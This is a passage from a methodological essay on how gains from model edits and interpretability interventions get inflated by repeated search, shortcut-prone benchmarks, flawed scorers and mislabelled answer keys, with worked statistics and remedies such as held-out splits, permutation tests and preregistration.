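where Φ(*x*) is the chance that any single one is below *x*. The best gain then averages 3.1 points. On its own, a gain of that size would have a p-value of 0.002, but this search turns up one at least as large about half the time (own calculations). A simple correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of edits tried, and under it the best head would need a gain of about 4 points.

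Scores are rarely independent, since many edits change the same answers. If every pair of scores has the same correlation ρ, the average best gain is √(1 − ρ) times what it would be if the scores were independent. The table gives the average best gain in standard errors (own calculations).

| Edits tried | Independent scores | Correlation of 0.5 | Correlation of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
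| 5 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 20 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 672 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.7 | 1.2 |

Most of the inflation comes from the first hundred tries. A search over 32 layers, 20 features in each and 16 steering strengths has 10,240 candidates, but neighbouring strengths of one feature give nearly the same answers, so the search amounts to far fewer separate tries. If the model samples its answers and the researcher compares every edit with the same unedited run, an unlucky unedited run also inflates the measured gain of every edit.

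The standard error also grows with the share of answers an edit changes. On 2,000 questions, it is about 1 point for an edit that changes 20% of the answers and 0.3 points for one that changes 2% (own calculation). Among edits with no true effect, those that change the most answers therefore have the most widely scattered scores and are the most likely to rank first.

Searches do find real improvements, but even a good edit normally has a smaller gain on the test set than on the questions used to choose it. Suppose the candidates' true effects vary around zero with a standard deviation of τ, and each measurement has a standard error of σ. On average, the winner's true effect is τ²/(τ² + σ²) of its measured gain. If τ and σ are both 1 point, the best of 672 edits gains about 4.4 points on the questions used to choose it and 2.2 points on new ones (own calculation).

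Transluce warned about an informal version of the same problem, overfitting in Monitor. Nguyen and colleagues avoided the problem by finalizing their choice of heads before the held-out test.

### Choosing a different edit for every question

The inflation can be much larger when researchers pick the best edit separately for each question. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues did this in *Hopping Too Late* (2024) with a method called back-patching. They studied prompts that need two facts, such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model has to identify the performer as John Lennon and then his spouse as Yoko Ono.

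Their analysis suggested that models find the first fact in early layers, at the word "Imagine", and the second in later layers, at the end of the prompt. If the first fact arrives late, the remaining layers may not contain the knowledge needed for the second. In four of the six models, Lennon's counterpart became readable later, on average, when the final answer was wrong. The largest relative delay was in Llama 3 8B, from layer 8.9 to layer 11.9. In the other two models, it became readable slightly earlier.

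Back-patching gives the model another chance to use its early layers.

1. Run the prompt and save the state of the residual stream at one token in a later layer.
2. Run the same prompt again, and put the saved state into an earlier layer at the same token.
3. Let the model continue from there and write its answer, always taking the most probable word.

Biran and colleagues tried this on prompts where the model knew both facts separately but got the combined question wrong. They had removed prompts that the model could answer with part of the question missing. They tested two tokens, the last one in the first part ("Imagine") and the last one in the whole prompt ("is"). I calculated the number of layer pairs in the table.

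| Model | Layer pairs per token | Wrong answers tested | Fixed at "Imagine" (%) | Fixed at "is" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 496 | 351 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 780 | 413 | 32.4 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 496 | 371 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3,160 | 595 | 57.3 | 57.8 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 496 | 202 | 66.3 | 56.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 630 | 372 | 63.2 | 61.8 |

These percentages, from 32% to 66%, are the shares of errors for which at least one pair of layers produced the right answer. A model with 32 layers has 32 × 31 / 2 = 496 ways to move a state from a later layer to an earlier one, so each question had 496 chances at each token. If every patch had the same independent chance of working, 0.11% would be enough to fix 41% of the errors, and 0.22% would fix 66% (own calculations). Patches between neighbouring layers probably succeed or fail together, which would make the true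 average higher, but the published rates are compatible with most patches failing on most questions.

The same rule hides broken answers. Biran and colleagues report that correct answers stayed at 100% in every model, but their rule would count a correct answer as broken only if all 496 patches spoiled it. Some of those patches move a state back by a single layer, which will often change very little. A patch that fixed ten errors and spoiled a hundred correct answers would not show up as harmful in these figures.

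The back-patching paper acknowledges part of this. Its abstract says that for these errors "there exists a back-patch" that works, and the paper explains that the method isn't practical without a way to choose the layers in advance. It also says that asking the model to reason in steps would probably work far better. But one section title says, less carefully, that back-patching improves performance.

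The pattern of successes is better evidence for their account than the totals. At the end of the prompt, most successful patches moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as one would expect if the model needed another pass through its early layers. But a patch into a late layer leaves little computation in which the answer could change, so almost any disturbance might produce part of this pattern.

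### What a fixed pair or random tries would show

The researchers could have chosen one pair of layers using some questions and then applied it to others, including those the model got right. This would have given them an ordinary fix rate and break rate. They could also have tried 496 random disturbances of similar size to measure how many errors disappear when a model gets that many chances. Later studies tried versions of both tests.

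Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun (2024), in *Racing Thoughts*, used back-patching on questions about words whose meaning depends on context. For example, a prompt might contain "I am holding a fishing rod. I see a bank", mixed with unrelated sentences. Gemma 2 9B was asked whether the bank is a geographical feature and whether it is a financial institution. It had to answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so a general bias towards either answer couldn't help. They proposed that the model makes mistakes when it processes the question using a representation of "bank" whose meaning earlier layers have not yet settled.

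They also searched the layers separately for each pair of questions, but they added a control that had many tries too. They added random noise to the word's state 20 times at each layer tested, and counted a success if any try worked. The noise helped only very slightly, far less than back-patching, which is evidence that back-patching does more than give the model extra chances. But the control is still too mild, because the noise was only 1% or 5% of the size of the state, and a state from a much later layer probably differs from the original by far more.

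A third edit in the study provides stronger evidence. The researchers took the state of "bank" from a prompt without the unrelated sentences and put it into the same layer of the harder prompt. They tried this cross-patching once per layer, compared with 20 tries for the noise, and it still raised accuracy reliably on all three datasets, so the content of the inserted state must have mattered. However, the edit needs an easier version of the prompt, which someone using the model wouldn't normally have.

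For the ambiguous words, searching for a pair of layers that worked on each question had raised accuracy by more than 30 points. Lepori and colleagues also tested each pair across all the questions. No single pair came close to that gain, although many gave modest gains, and patching late states into the earliest layers regularly lowered accuracy. Lepori and colleagues suggest that different questions need different pairs. That may be true, but choosing whichever pair happened to work for each question would produce the same gap. To tell these explanations apart, someone would have to predict the right pair for a new question before trying it.

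In *When Do Composition Errors Change Decisions?* (November 2026), Serval tested back-patching with fixed pairs of layers. He asked SmolLM3 to add two numbers of days to a day of the week, screened 78 pairs of layers on 210 questions, and re-tested the best two. As a control, he patched in the state from a different prompt with a different answer. The table shows how far back-patching beat that control, in percentage points.

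| Questions | Layer 16 into 13 | Layer 19 into 10 |
|---|---|---|
| First run, 210 used for screening | +7.7 | +1.4 |
| Second run, 420 others | +2.8 | +8.8 |
| Third run, the original 210 | +7.6 | +1.4 |
| Third run, 420 fresh | +8.6 | −1.0 |

Serval concludes that effects of this size don't reliably show where a model computes the second step. The second pair's results support him, since its advantage appeared in some comparisons but not others. The first pair did better than his conclusion suggests. It beat the control every time, and its 95% interval on the 420 fresh questions was 5.0 to 12.1 points.

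But an edit can beat this control without repairing the model, because inserting a state from the wrong prompt can lower accuracy. In the first two runs, accuracy with back-patching was between 33% and 40%. The unedited model scored 36% on two-step questions in one of Serval's measurements and 32% in another, so the improvement is at most about 8 points and could be zero (own calculation). That is much less than fixing 32% to 66% of errors, as reported under the any-pair rule, though the task and model are different.

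*Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) describes back-patching in models that take both images and text, using the best setting for each model and task. When the researchers repeated the patch up to ten times, they found that accuracy fell after the first application in all but one combination of model and task. They attribute this to the states drifting further from those that occurred in training. Selection might also contribute, since a setting chosen because it did best with one application will tend to do worse after any change.

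### Two explanations of the same successes

In January 2026, Liu, Liu and colleagues offered a different explanation of back-patching in *Layer-Order Inversion*. They used questions with up to four steps and tried to read the intermediate and final answers from the model's states. If models worked strictly one step at a time, the first intermediate answer should become readable before the final one. In Llama 3 8B, the final answer became readable first in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions.

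They propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including the final answer, and that later attention layers select one. On this account, an error can occur because the early layers recalled the answer too weakly, even if nothing arrived too late. Patching a later state into an early layer strengthens that recall.

Liu and colleagues ran no new back-patching experiment, so their account depends on when the answers became readable. That measurement also has a selection problem, because they recorded the earliest layer at which any of several attempts produced the right name, and a lucky guess can only make that layer earlier. They recognised that random text from early layers may mention a common country or city, and repeated the analysis with a stricter filter that removed the 90% of outputs least related to the question. For four-step questions, the final answer had originally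 appeared an average of 1.4 layers before the first intermediate answer. With the stricter filter, the lead was 0.2 layers (own calculation).

The averages showed no reversal for two-step questions, the only kind that Biran and colleagues tested. The new account is therefore weakest for the questions used in the back-patching experiments, though it still fits their results. Both accounts predict that moving a late state into an early layer will sometimes help, so we can't tell which is right from the number of errors fixed.

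### An edit chosen across layers and autoencoders

It is easier to assess how an edit was selected when researchers publish every setting. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, tried to stop the image model CLIP from relying on misleading cues. In one task, CLIP had to classify celebrity portraits by gender without using blond hair as a cue. They set to zero the SAE features that were more active on average for blond people by at least some threshold.

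The threshold was chosen properly. For each combination of 12 layers and five SAEs, many values were tried on a validation set, and the edit was then scored on a held-out test set using the best one. The SAEs differed in their training images and in how many features could be active at once. Two combinations are missing, leaving 58.

The main measure was accuracy on the worst group, which started at 77.78%. All its values are multiples of 1/180, so the group probably had 180 images, of which CLIP classified 140 correctly (own calculation). The best edits reached 81.11%, or 146 images. Even if the edit caused no new errors, a gain of six images would be barely significant under McNemar's test (*p* = 0.03), and it would not be significant after any reasonable correction for 58 settings.

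Joseph and colleagues chose the layer and SAE less carefully than the threshold. The main table gives the best SAE for each layer, and for this task its figures always match the highest scores in the full results, so they seem to have used the test scores to choose. For a second task, with photographs of birds, the table shows layer 2 raising overall accuracy from 68.81% to 71.95% and worst-group accuracy from 22.43% to 24.61%, but these gains come from different SAEs. The SAE that reached 71.95% overall lowered worst-group accuracy to 21.65%.

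The full results are still good evidence that the portrait edits had a real effect. Of the 58 settings, 40 improved the worst group, 18 left it unchanged and none made it worse. Luck alone would have produced some losses, although the 58 results aren't independent because the edits were all scored on the same images. The average gain was two images, or 1.1 points, and the largest was six images, or 3.3 points (own calculations). The average is a fairer estimate of the gain from an arbitrary choice of layer and SAE.

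Zeroing random SAE features left the worst group with 140 images classified correctly in all 58 settings. Joseph and colleagues also used a looser threshold that let other groups lose up to 4% accuracy. The best edit then classified 156 images correctly, compared with 142 for the best random one. Both figures are the best of 58, so the comparison is fair in that respect. But most SAE features are inactive on any given image, so removing random ones hardly affects the model.

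Zeroing ordinary neurons is a harder test. Under the looser rule, the best of 12 layers reached 145 images. The headline comparison favors SAEs because it takes the best of 58 results for them and only 12 for neurons. But the best result for a single type of SAE across the same 12 layers was 156 (own calculation), so the advantage of SAE features doesn't come just from more tries.

The same study's experiment with misleading written words is a cleaner test. The researchers chose one layer and set the edit's two thresholds using ImageNet photographs with words added artificially, then scored the edit on three separate collections of attacked images. Accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on normal ImageNet photographs fell by 0.7 points.

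### Comparing a finding with explicit alternatives

In a well-known 2009 neuroscience study, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Standard methods found places in its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests, a problem known as multiple comparisons.

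*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. To demonstrate this, the researchers replaced the trained weights of BERT, an early language model, with random ones and gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. They tested many directions in many layers for a correlation with whether the review was positive. Some directions passed the usual 5% threshold, although this network had learned nothing about reviews. An ordinary correction for multiple tests would remove these results.

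It would not remove the harder cases, in which a method finds a large effect in a random network as well. The paper therefore proposes comparing each finding with an explicit alternative. The researcher builds *B* networks that lack the mechanism in question, runs the whole analysis on each, and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of alternatives that score at least as high as the real network) / (*B* + 1).

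With 20 alternatives, the smallest possible p-value is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. For probes of review sentiment, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than 100 randomly reset copies. For grammatical categories, only the middle layers did significantly better than the copies. Much of what a probe detects is therefore available from the words themselves, regardless of what the network computes. The method can also confirm a finding, as it did for the small language model Pythia-160m, whose final layers encoded the locations of places significantly better than copies with the same word vectors and random layers.

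A network with random weights is a poor baseline for judging a repair, since it has few right answers to gain or lose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists other baselines, including shuffled labels, random rotations of the activations and partly trained versions of the model. For an edit, a researcher could shuffle the labels that guided the choice of components, repeat the entire search, and measure the gain from the best edit it finds.

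Correcting for the number of tries doesn't help when several explanations fit equally well. The paper gives a small example in which components *A* and *B* both copy the input, and the output is on if either is on. Keeping either component alone reproduces the output perfectly. The researcher can discover that both are connected to the output only by changing them separately. If a model's error had this structure, removing either component alone would fix nothing, and a search that ranked components one at a time would miss the pair (own inference).

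### Keeping the choice separate from the score

The most dependable remedy is to divide the questions into discovery, tuning and test sets before starting. Researchers use the discovery set to find components, the tuning set to choose the number and strength of changes, and the test set once, for the final score. Related questions, such as several about one passage, should go into the same set. Otherwise an edit fitted to one of them may appear to generalise when it succeeds on the others.

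Before the test, the researchers should freeze everything that could affect the result: the components, strength, prompt, decoding settings and scoring rule. If they test five frozen edits and report only the best, they are still selecting on the test questions. This inflates the score less than the original selection did, by about 1.2 standard errors if the scores are independent. To avoid this, they can choose one edit on the tuning set or report all five and correct for the number tested.

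Splitting a benchmark leaves fewer questions for the test. Testing on 500 questions instead of 1,000 increases the standard error by about 41%. Cross-validation makes better use of a small benchmark. The researcher divides it into, for example, five parts, runs the whole search on four, scores the chosen edit on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Each round may choose a different edit, so the average score measures how well the search procedure works, not how good any one edit is.

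If no untouched questions remain, a permutation test can account for the search over candidate edits. The test can use each candidate's result on each question, recorded as +1 for a fix, −1 for a break and 0 for no change.

1. Toss a coin for each question. On heads, reverse the signs of all the candidates' results on that question, so that fixes become breaks and breaks become fixes.
2. Calculate every candidate's net gain again and record the highest.
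3. Repeat this 999 times, and count how often the highest shuffled gain is at least as large as the real one.
4. Add 1 to the count and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

Reversing all the candidates together preserves the correlations between them, so the researcher needn't guess how many of the edits were effectively separate. The test takes little compute when the list of candidates is fixed, because it doesn't rerun the model. It takes more for a search in stages, such as one that ranks single heads and then combines the top ten, because each shuffle may produce a different top ten whose combinations the researcher would have to run. This procedure tests only whether the best gain is larger than the search would find by chance, and doesn't correct the size of that gain.

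Readers can make these checks themselves if a paper reports every candidate, including failed edits, abandoned layers and strengths, and which answers each edit fixed or broke. Readers of the CLIP study needed its full results to see that the average gain was a third of the best one, and that one row of its main table combined two edits.

Researchers can go further by preregistering the final test. Before running it, they publish a plan that names the edit, the questions, the main measure and the result that would count against their claim. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that psychologists adopted this practice after many published findings in their field failed to replicate. For a repair, the plan should also list the correct answers the researchers will check for damage, since they could otherwise choose a reassuring set afterwards. They can still try thousands of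 edits before preregistering, as long as they treat the best one as a hypothesis and test it on questions they didn't use to choose it.

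## Whether the gain depends on the benchmark or its scoring

An edit can beat random controls, pass McNemar's test and succeed on held-out questions without being the repair its designers intended. The discovery set and the held-out test set usually come from the same benchmark and use the same scorer. If the benchmark rewards something other than the intended ability, or the scorer misreads certain answers, both sets have the same fault, so testing on held-out questions won't reveal it.

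### Questions with a shortcut

In all 1,280 of Transluce's decimal comparisons, the number with fewer decimal digits is the larger one, as 9.8 is larger than 9.11. A model that always picked the shorter number would therefore score 100% without comparing values. Silencing the "bible verses" neurons in Monitor raised accuracy by 21 points. That gain is equally consistent with the model no longer reading decimals as verses and with the edit giving it a mild preference for shorter numbers.

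Pairs such as 9.1 and 9.13, where the longer number is larger, would separate the two explanations.

| Pair | Larger number | Choice by verse order | Choice by a preference for short numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | 9.8 | 9.11, wrong | 9.8, right |
| 9.1 and 9.13 | 9.13 | 9.13, right | 9.1, wrong |
| 9.3 and 9.8 | 9.8 | 9.8, right | No preference |

Verse order gives the right answer in the second row, so a model that reads decimals as verses should do well on such pairs before the edit. If the edit only removes that reading, accuracy should rise on first-row pairs and stay high on second-row pairs. If the edit makes the model favour shorter numbers, accuracy on second-row pairs should fall. A model that always chooses the shorter number scores 50% on an even mix of the two kinds. Pairs of equal length would show whether the edit has damaged the model's general ability to compare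 decimals.

Zeroing random neurons can't reveal this problem, because random neurons are unlikely to push the model towards short numbers. A better precaution is to score a few crude rules, such as "choose the shorter option" or "choose the first one", on the test before editing the model. If one of them does much better than guessing, the test needs new questions on which that rule fails.

### Answers that the scorer misreads

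In the medical triage study, Qwen answered in free text, and a program counted an answer as detecting a hazard if it contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911", "ambulance" or "call your doctor". But the prompt had Qwen advise a care coordinator, so it often recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider", which matches nothing on the list. When Basu and colleagues used a better parser, the unedited model's sensitivity rose from 0.451 to 0.729, or from 65 of the 144 hazards to 105. If the new parser accepts everything the old one did, Qwen had already recommended action in 40 of the 79 cases that the old parser counted as missed (own calculation).

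Basu and colleagues argue that the parser's weakness affects edited and unedited answers equally and so doesn't bias the measured effect of an edit. That would be true if edits never changed the wording of an answer. Let *s* be the share of hazards for which the model recommends action, and *r* the share of those recommendations that use a phrase from the list. Then

measured sensitivity = *s* × *r*.

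If we treat the better parser as correct, *s* is 105/144, or 0.73, and *r* is 65/105, or 0.62. An edit that raised *r* to 0.76 without changing *s* would increase the count from 65 to 80 (own calculation), the same net gain of 15 as the study's best edit.

It is a serious possibility that the gain depends on the scoring, because the study's steering direction points from missed hazards towards caught ones, and those labels seem to have come from the first parser. If half the misses were recommendations worded differently from the phrases on the parser's list, the direction points partly towards those phrases. Scoring the steered answers with the better parser would show how many of the 19 fixes remain.

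Scoring by a list of phrases can also give credit to responses that don't deserve it. A program that only looks for matches would count "There is no need to call 911" as a detected hazard because it contains a listed phrase.

Mathematics tests have similar flaws. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes a grader for GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, that takes the last number in a response as the answer. If a model writes "She has 40 apples, 5 more than on Monday", the grader takes 5 as the answer instead of 40. An edit that made the model stop after "40 apples" would appear to have improved its arithmetic. Most of the gain that Gan and Isola found on such word problems came from better formatting.

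### Facts scored with part of the answer supplied

Scoring has distorted results most clearly in research on editing facts. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that three language models had answered wrongly and tried to correct the errors one at a time with six editing methods, including ROME. Hase and colleagues, by contrast, had inserted false facts. The average success rate was about 96% by the field's usual scoring, but 39% when the edited models had to answer as they would in ordinary use.

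The usual scoring relies on teacher forcing. One of the questions is "To whom was Grete Stern married?", and the answer is Horacio Coppola. Call the question *q* and the tokens of the correct answer *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. For each token, the evaluator gives the model the question and all the correct tokens before it, then takes the model's most probable next token:

*ŷ*ⱼ = the most probable token given *q*, *y*₁, …, *y*ⱼ₋₁.

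In ordinary use, the model has only its own earlier tokens to continue from:

*ŷ*ⱼ = the most probable token given *q*, *ŷ*₁, …, *ŷ*ⱼ₋₁.

A model that would have started with the wrong first name still receives "Horacio" and gets credit for predicting "Coppola" next. The evaluator also checks no more tokens than the correct answer contains, so the score doesn't depend on whether the model stops at the right point.

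Yang and colleagues measured these effects on 3,000 questions with Llama-3-8B. The table shows results for ROME, another method called WISE, and the average of the five methods they tested on this model, as the scoring becomes more realistic one step at a time. I calculated the averages.

| Scoring | ROME (%) | WISE (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scoring | 98.5 | 90.8 | 97.1 |
| Task instructions added before the question | 93.0 | 83.8 | 80.5 |
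| Model continues from its own tokens | 85.1 | 59.2 | 61.3 |
| Language model judges the answer, with no credit for partial matches | 78.3 | 48.2 | 54.5 |
| Model decides when to stop | 55.6 | 10.8 | 34.4 |

Supplying the correct earlier tokens added 19 points in this sequence, but that figure depends on the order of the steps. Without the task instructions, supplying those tokens added only 4 points, while cutting answers to the right length added 61 (own calculations).

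The last step is the most debatable. Some edited models gave the right name and then repeated it, which a reader might accept. Others contradicted themselves, such as one that answered "April 1st" and then said it "ends at noon on April 2nd". *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) points out that most target answers have fewer than five tokens, while evaluations often let the model write up to 512. So 39% may be too low for a reader who would ignore the extra text. But nobody could get 96% in practice, because that would require already having the answer.

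*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) explains that many studies use another score, which counts an edit as successful if the edited model assigns a higher probability to the new fact than to the old one. The model could meet that standard and still give a different answer. Practice is changing, and *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) uses free generation as a core measure.

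### Two kinds of case in one dataset

The triage study combined 200 cases written by a physician with 200 real messages from patients. Hazards made up 132 of the written cases (66%) but only 12 of the real messages (6%). A classifier that could tell the two sources apart, and knew nothing about medicine, could call every written case a hazard. It would catch 132 of the 144 hazards, or 91.7%, and correctly clear 188 of the 256 benign cases, or 73.4%. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUROC is the average of those two rates:

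AUROC = (0.917 + 0.734) / 2 ≈ 0.83.

This rule would be right on 80% of all cases, compared with 70% for Qwen (own calculations).

The probe, with an AUROC of 0.982, must have used more than the source, because its AUROC within the written cases would be about 0.92 even if every pair it ranked wrongly came from them. Within the real messages, however, its AUROC could be as low as 0.70, and its 15 errors could include all 12 real hazards (own calculations). A hospital would use the probe on real messages, so it would need the results for those alone.

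Mixing sources can also hide what an edit does. Qwen was right on 54% of the written cases and 86.5% of the real messages. Suppose an edit turned one in five of Qwen's "benign" answers into "hazard", regardless of the case. On the written cases, it would fix about 14 errors and break 9 correct answers, a small gain. On the real messages, it would fix about 2 errors and break 34 correct answers (own calculations). Researchers could make this edit look good or bad by changing the mix of cases, so they should report the results for each source separately.

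### Questions with the wrong answer in the key

Benchmarks also contain wrong answers. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect and found that 3.8% of the images showed nothing from any ImageNet class. One photograph labelled "pier" shows a suspension bridge. Such estimates depend on the annotators' rules, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports an earlier estimate of about 20%.

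Language benchmarks have similar problems. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) took samples from 15 benchmarks and inspected every question that at least one of several leading models got wrong. They removed 26 of 300 GSM8K questions as badly written and corrected the answer to one more. Together these make up 9% of the sample, although the paper's introduction gives 5% for GSM8K. On three reading tests, they removed between 16% and 34% of the questions (own calculation). *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on an Arabic language model, cites an estimate that 6.49% of MMLU questions contain errors. Its own audit of 15 benchmark sets removed 5.3% of the questions overall, from 0.6% in one set to 18.2% in another.

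Wrong labels are more common among a model's errors than in the benchmark as a whole, which matters a great deal for repairs. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, used the new ImageNet labels to check the errors of 66 classifiers. One of them, a ResNet-50, got a quarter of the images wrong, and 28% of those had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Among the images that all 66 classifiers got wrong, the share was 61%. Guo relates these quantities by

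θ = π*c* / *f*,

where π is the share of wrong labels in the benchmark, *f* the share of images the model gets wrong, *c* the share of mislabelled images it gets wrong, and θ the share of wrong labels among its errors. For the ResNet-50, *c* comes to about 63%, while the classifier failed on only about 20% of correctly labelled images (own calculation). Collecting a model's errors therefore also collects the benchmark's mistakes.

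"Fixing" one of these errors means making the model agree with a wrong label. Because the suspension bridge is labeled "pier", the scorer marks "suspension bridge" wrong and counts an edit that changes the answer to "pier" as a repair. It also counts an edit that changes "pier" to "suspension bridge" as breaking a correct answer. Shah and colleagues used the original ImageNet labels when they corrected a ResNet-50's errors one by one. If its errors resembled those of Guo's classifier, more than a quarter of the repairs had a wrong label as their target.

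Answer keys for arithmetic benchmarks can be unreliable too. According to *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, some GSM8K solutions treat percentage growth as if it added the same amount each year, so a model would have to calculate growth incorrectly to match the key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a GSM8K question where 107 of 134 models chose an answer that fits the more natural reading of the English but differs from the key.

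Correcting a benchmark's answer key can erase a small gain. The hypothetical edit in the first section fixed 20 errors and broke 16 correct answers. If the answer key was wrong for 28% of the errors, about six of the 20 fixes would really be changes to a wrong answer. If the model had originally been right in those six cases, and the 16 broken answers had really been correct, the edit would have fixed 14 answers and broken 22 (own calculation).

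Changing how a benchmark is scored can change which answers count as correct while barely changing overall accuracy. Guo rescored the best of 103 models on 4,767 images from ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that another model had persistently misclassified. He accepted only classes that the annotators had found in the image. Accuracy rose by just one point, from 64.3% to 65.3%, but 26% of the model's errors became correct and 13% of its correct answers became errors. Rescoring alone changed the status of about 840 answers (own calculation).

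An edit usually changes few answers, so researchers can check for label errors on only the questions where the answer changed, instead of relabeling the whole benchmark. Someone can do this without knowing which answer came from which model. The fixed and broken answers need equal scrutiny, since checking only the broken ones would bias the result in the edit's favor.

Someone who has time to check only some of the questions should start with those on which many models agree on an answer that differs from the key. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports such an audit of a medical benchmark. On 94 questions, none of 12 models gave the key's answer, and at least eight agreed on a different one. The audit rejected the key's answer on 59 of them. Because the auditor and the second reviewer were language models and might share the 12 models' mistakes, the researchers have released the flagged questions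 for clinicians to review.

### Rewording the question and asking again

An edit that repairs an ability should also work on questions that need the same ability but look different. When Yang and colleagues used ROME to edit facts in Llama-2, it corrected 58.5% of the questions the model had answered wrongly when they kept their original wording, and 41.1% when GPT-4 had paraphrased them. Averaged over all methods and models, the drop was smaller, from 38.9% to 35.1%, partly because some methods corrected few answers even with the original wording.

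Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, combined rewording with repeated tries. Their benchmark has 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Each family has an original and three variants, which may rename things, reorder clauses or change details of a picture, and may have a different answer. Each of 18 models tried every question six times. If a model is right on *c* of the six tries, the chance that four tries drawn from them are all right is

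C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4).

If a model answers a question correctly in five of six tries, the chance that four of those tries picked at random are all correct is 5/15, or 33%, although its accuracy on a single try is 83%. Multiplying the chances for the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 tries are correct.

| Model | Accuracy on a single try (%) | At least one of 16 tries right (%) | All 16 tries right (%) |
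|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 100.0 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 100.0 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 100.0 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 99.3 | 63.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 98.8 | 18.6 |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the strictest measure, although all were right on at least 95% of single tries. Much of this gap is arithmetic, since a model that sometimes fails is more likely to fail at least once in 16 tries than in one. If GPT-6.2 Astra's failures were spread evenly and independently, its 97.8% on single tries would become 70% for getting all 16 right (own calculation). It did much better because its failures were concentrated on a few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and the rest from questions it failed only sometimes.

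The pattern of failures within families is more useful for judging an edit than the totals. For each of the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had only one version that the model ever failed, and it solved the other three on every try. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. A model that fails one version of a question usually already has the ability to solve it, so fixing that version doesn't show that an edit added a missing ability. The edit may only have changed how the model responds to one detail, and it could make the model fail the three versions it already solved.

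Kelly and colleagues also compared models with themselves at different levels of reasoning effort, which shows how these measures can be used to assess a change to a model. Switching from low to high effort raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score from 90.9% to 95.6% on single tries, and from 63.1% to 80.5% on the strict score, which uses 16 tries. The gain varied widely by task. The strict score rose from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision. Someone who saw only the average might therefore expect extra reasoning to help more than it did with visual tasks such as counting objects in pictures.

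The same design would suit edits. For each error an edit is supposed to repair, a researcher could write three variants, then run the original and edited models several times on all four versions. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in a test panel had failed, so their scores are a poor estimate of reliability on everyday questions. Retesting a model from the panel could also produce improvements through regression to the mean. They largely avoided this second problem because 16 of the 18 models came out after they had finished collecting the questions.

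The researcher should also record why each try failed. In this benchmark, 95% of failures were wrong answers, and nearly all the rest were refusals or responses that reached the output limit. Claude Haiku 5.5 reached the limit on only 2.0% of tries, but these were spread over 14.7% of the families. Counting every failure without an answer as correct would raise its strict score from 41.6% to 45.6%. An edit that only shortened its responses might therefore appear to make the model more reliable.

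### Other datasets for the same skill

Testing on a second dataset helps most when that dataset doesn't share the first one's faults. Many image benchmarks reuse ImageNet's classes, and some reuse its pictures. Volkov and colleagues took images on which two quite different models agreed and checked how often the label disagreed with both. In six benchmarks derived from ImageNet, labels disagreed with both models 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as in ImageNet with its new labels. Half of ImageNet-Hard comes from ImageNet, and Guo found that 32% of the images he could check in that half had no correct answer in the answer key. Good results on such a benchmark may mean an edit works on harder images, or that it has moved the model closer to the same labelling mistakes.

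Newly written questions avoid inherited labels, but they can allow the same shortcut if they follow the old pattern. A thousand new decimal comparisons like 9.8 and 9.11 would repeat Transluce's problem. A useful transfer test changes the feature that might have made the first test misleading, such as the length of the numbers, the phrases in the answer or the source of the cases.

### Damage to other abilities

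Even a repair that transfers well may make the model worse at something else. Yang and colleagues applied 1,000 fact edits to a model in succession, as someone maintaining it might, then asked it questions unrelated to any of the edits. The average score across methods for preserving unrelated answers was only 21%. Most of that came from one method, GRACE, which stores its changes outside the model's original weights. GRACE preserved every unrelated answer but corrected only about 2% of the errors. The other methods averaged about 4% on preserving unrelated answers (own calculation). After a single edit, the side effects were minor, so testing edits one at a time would have missed nearly all of this damage.

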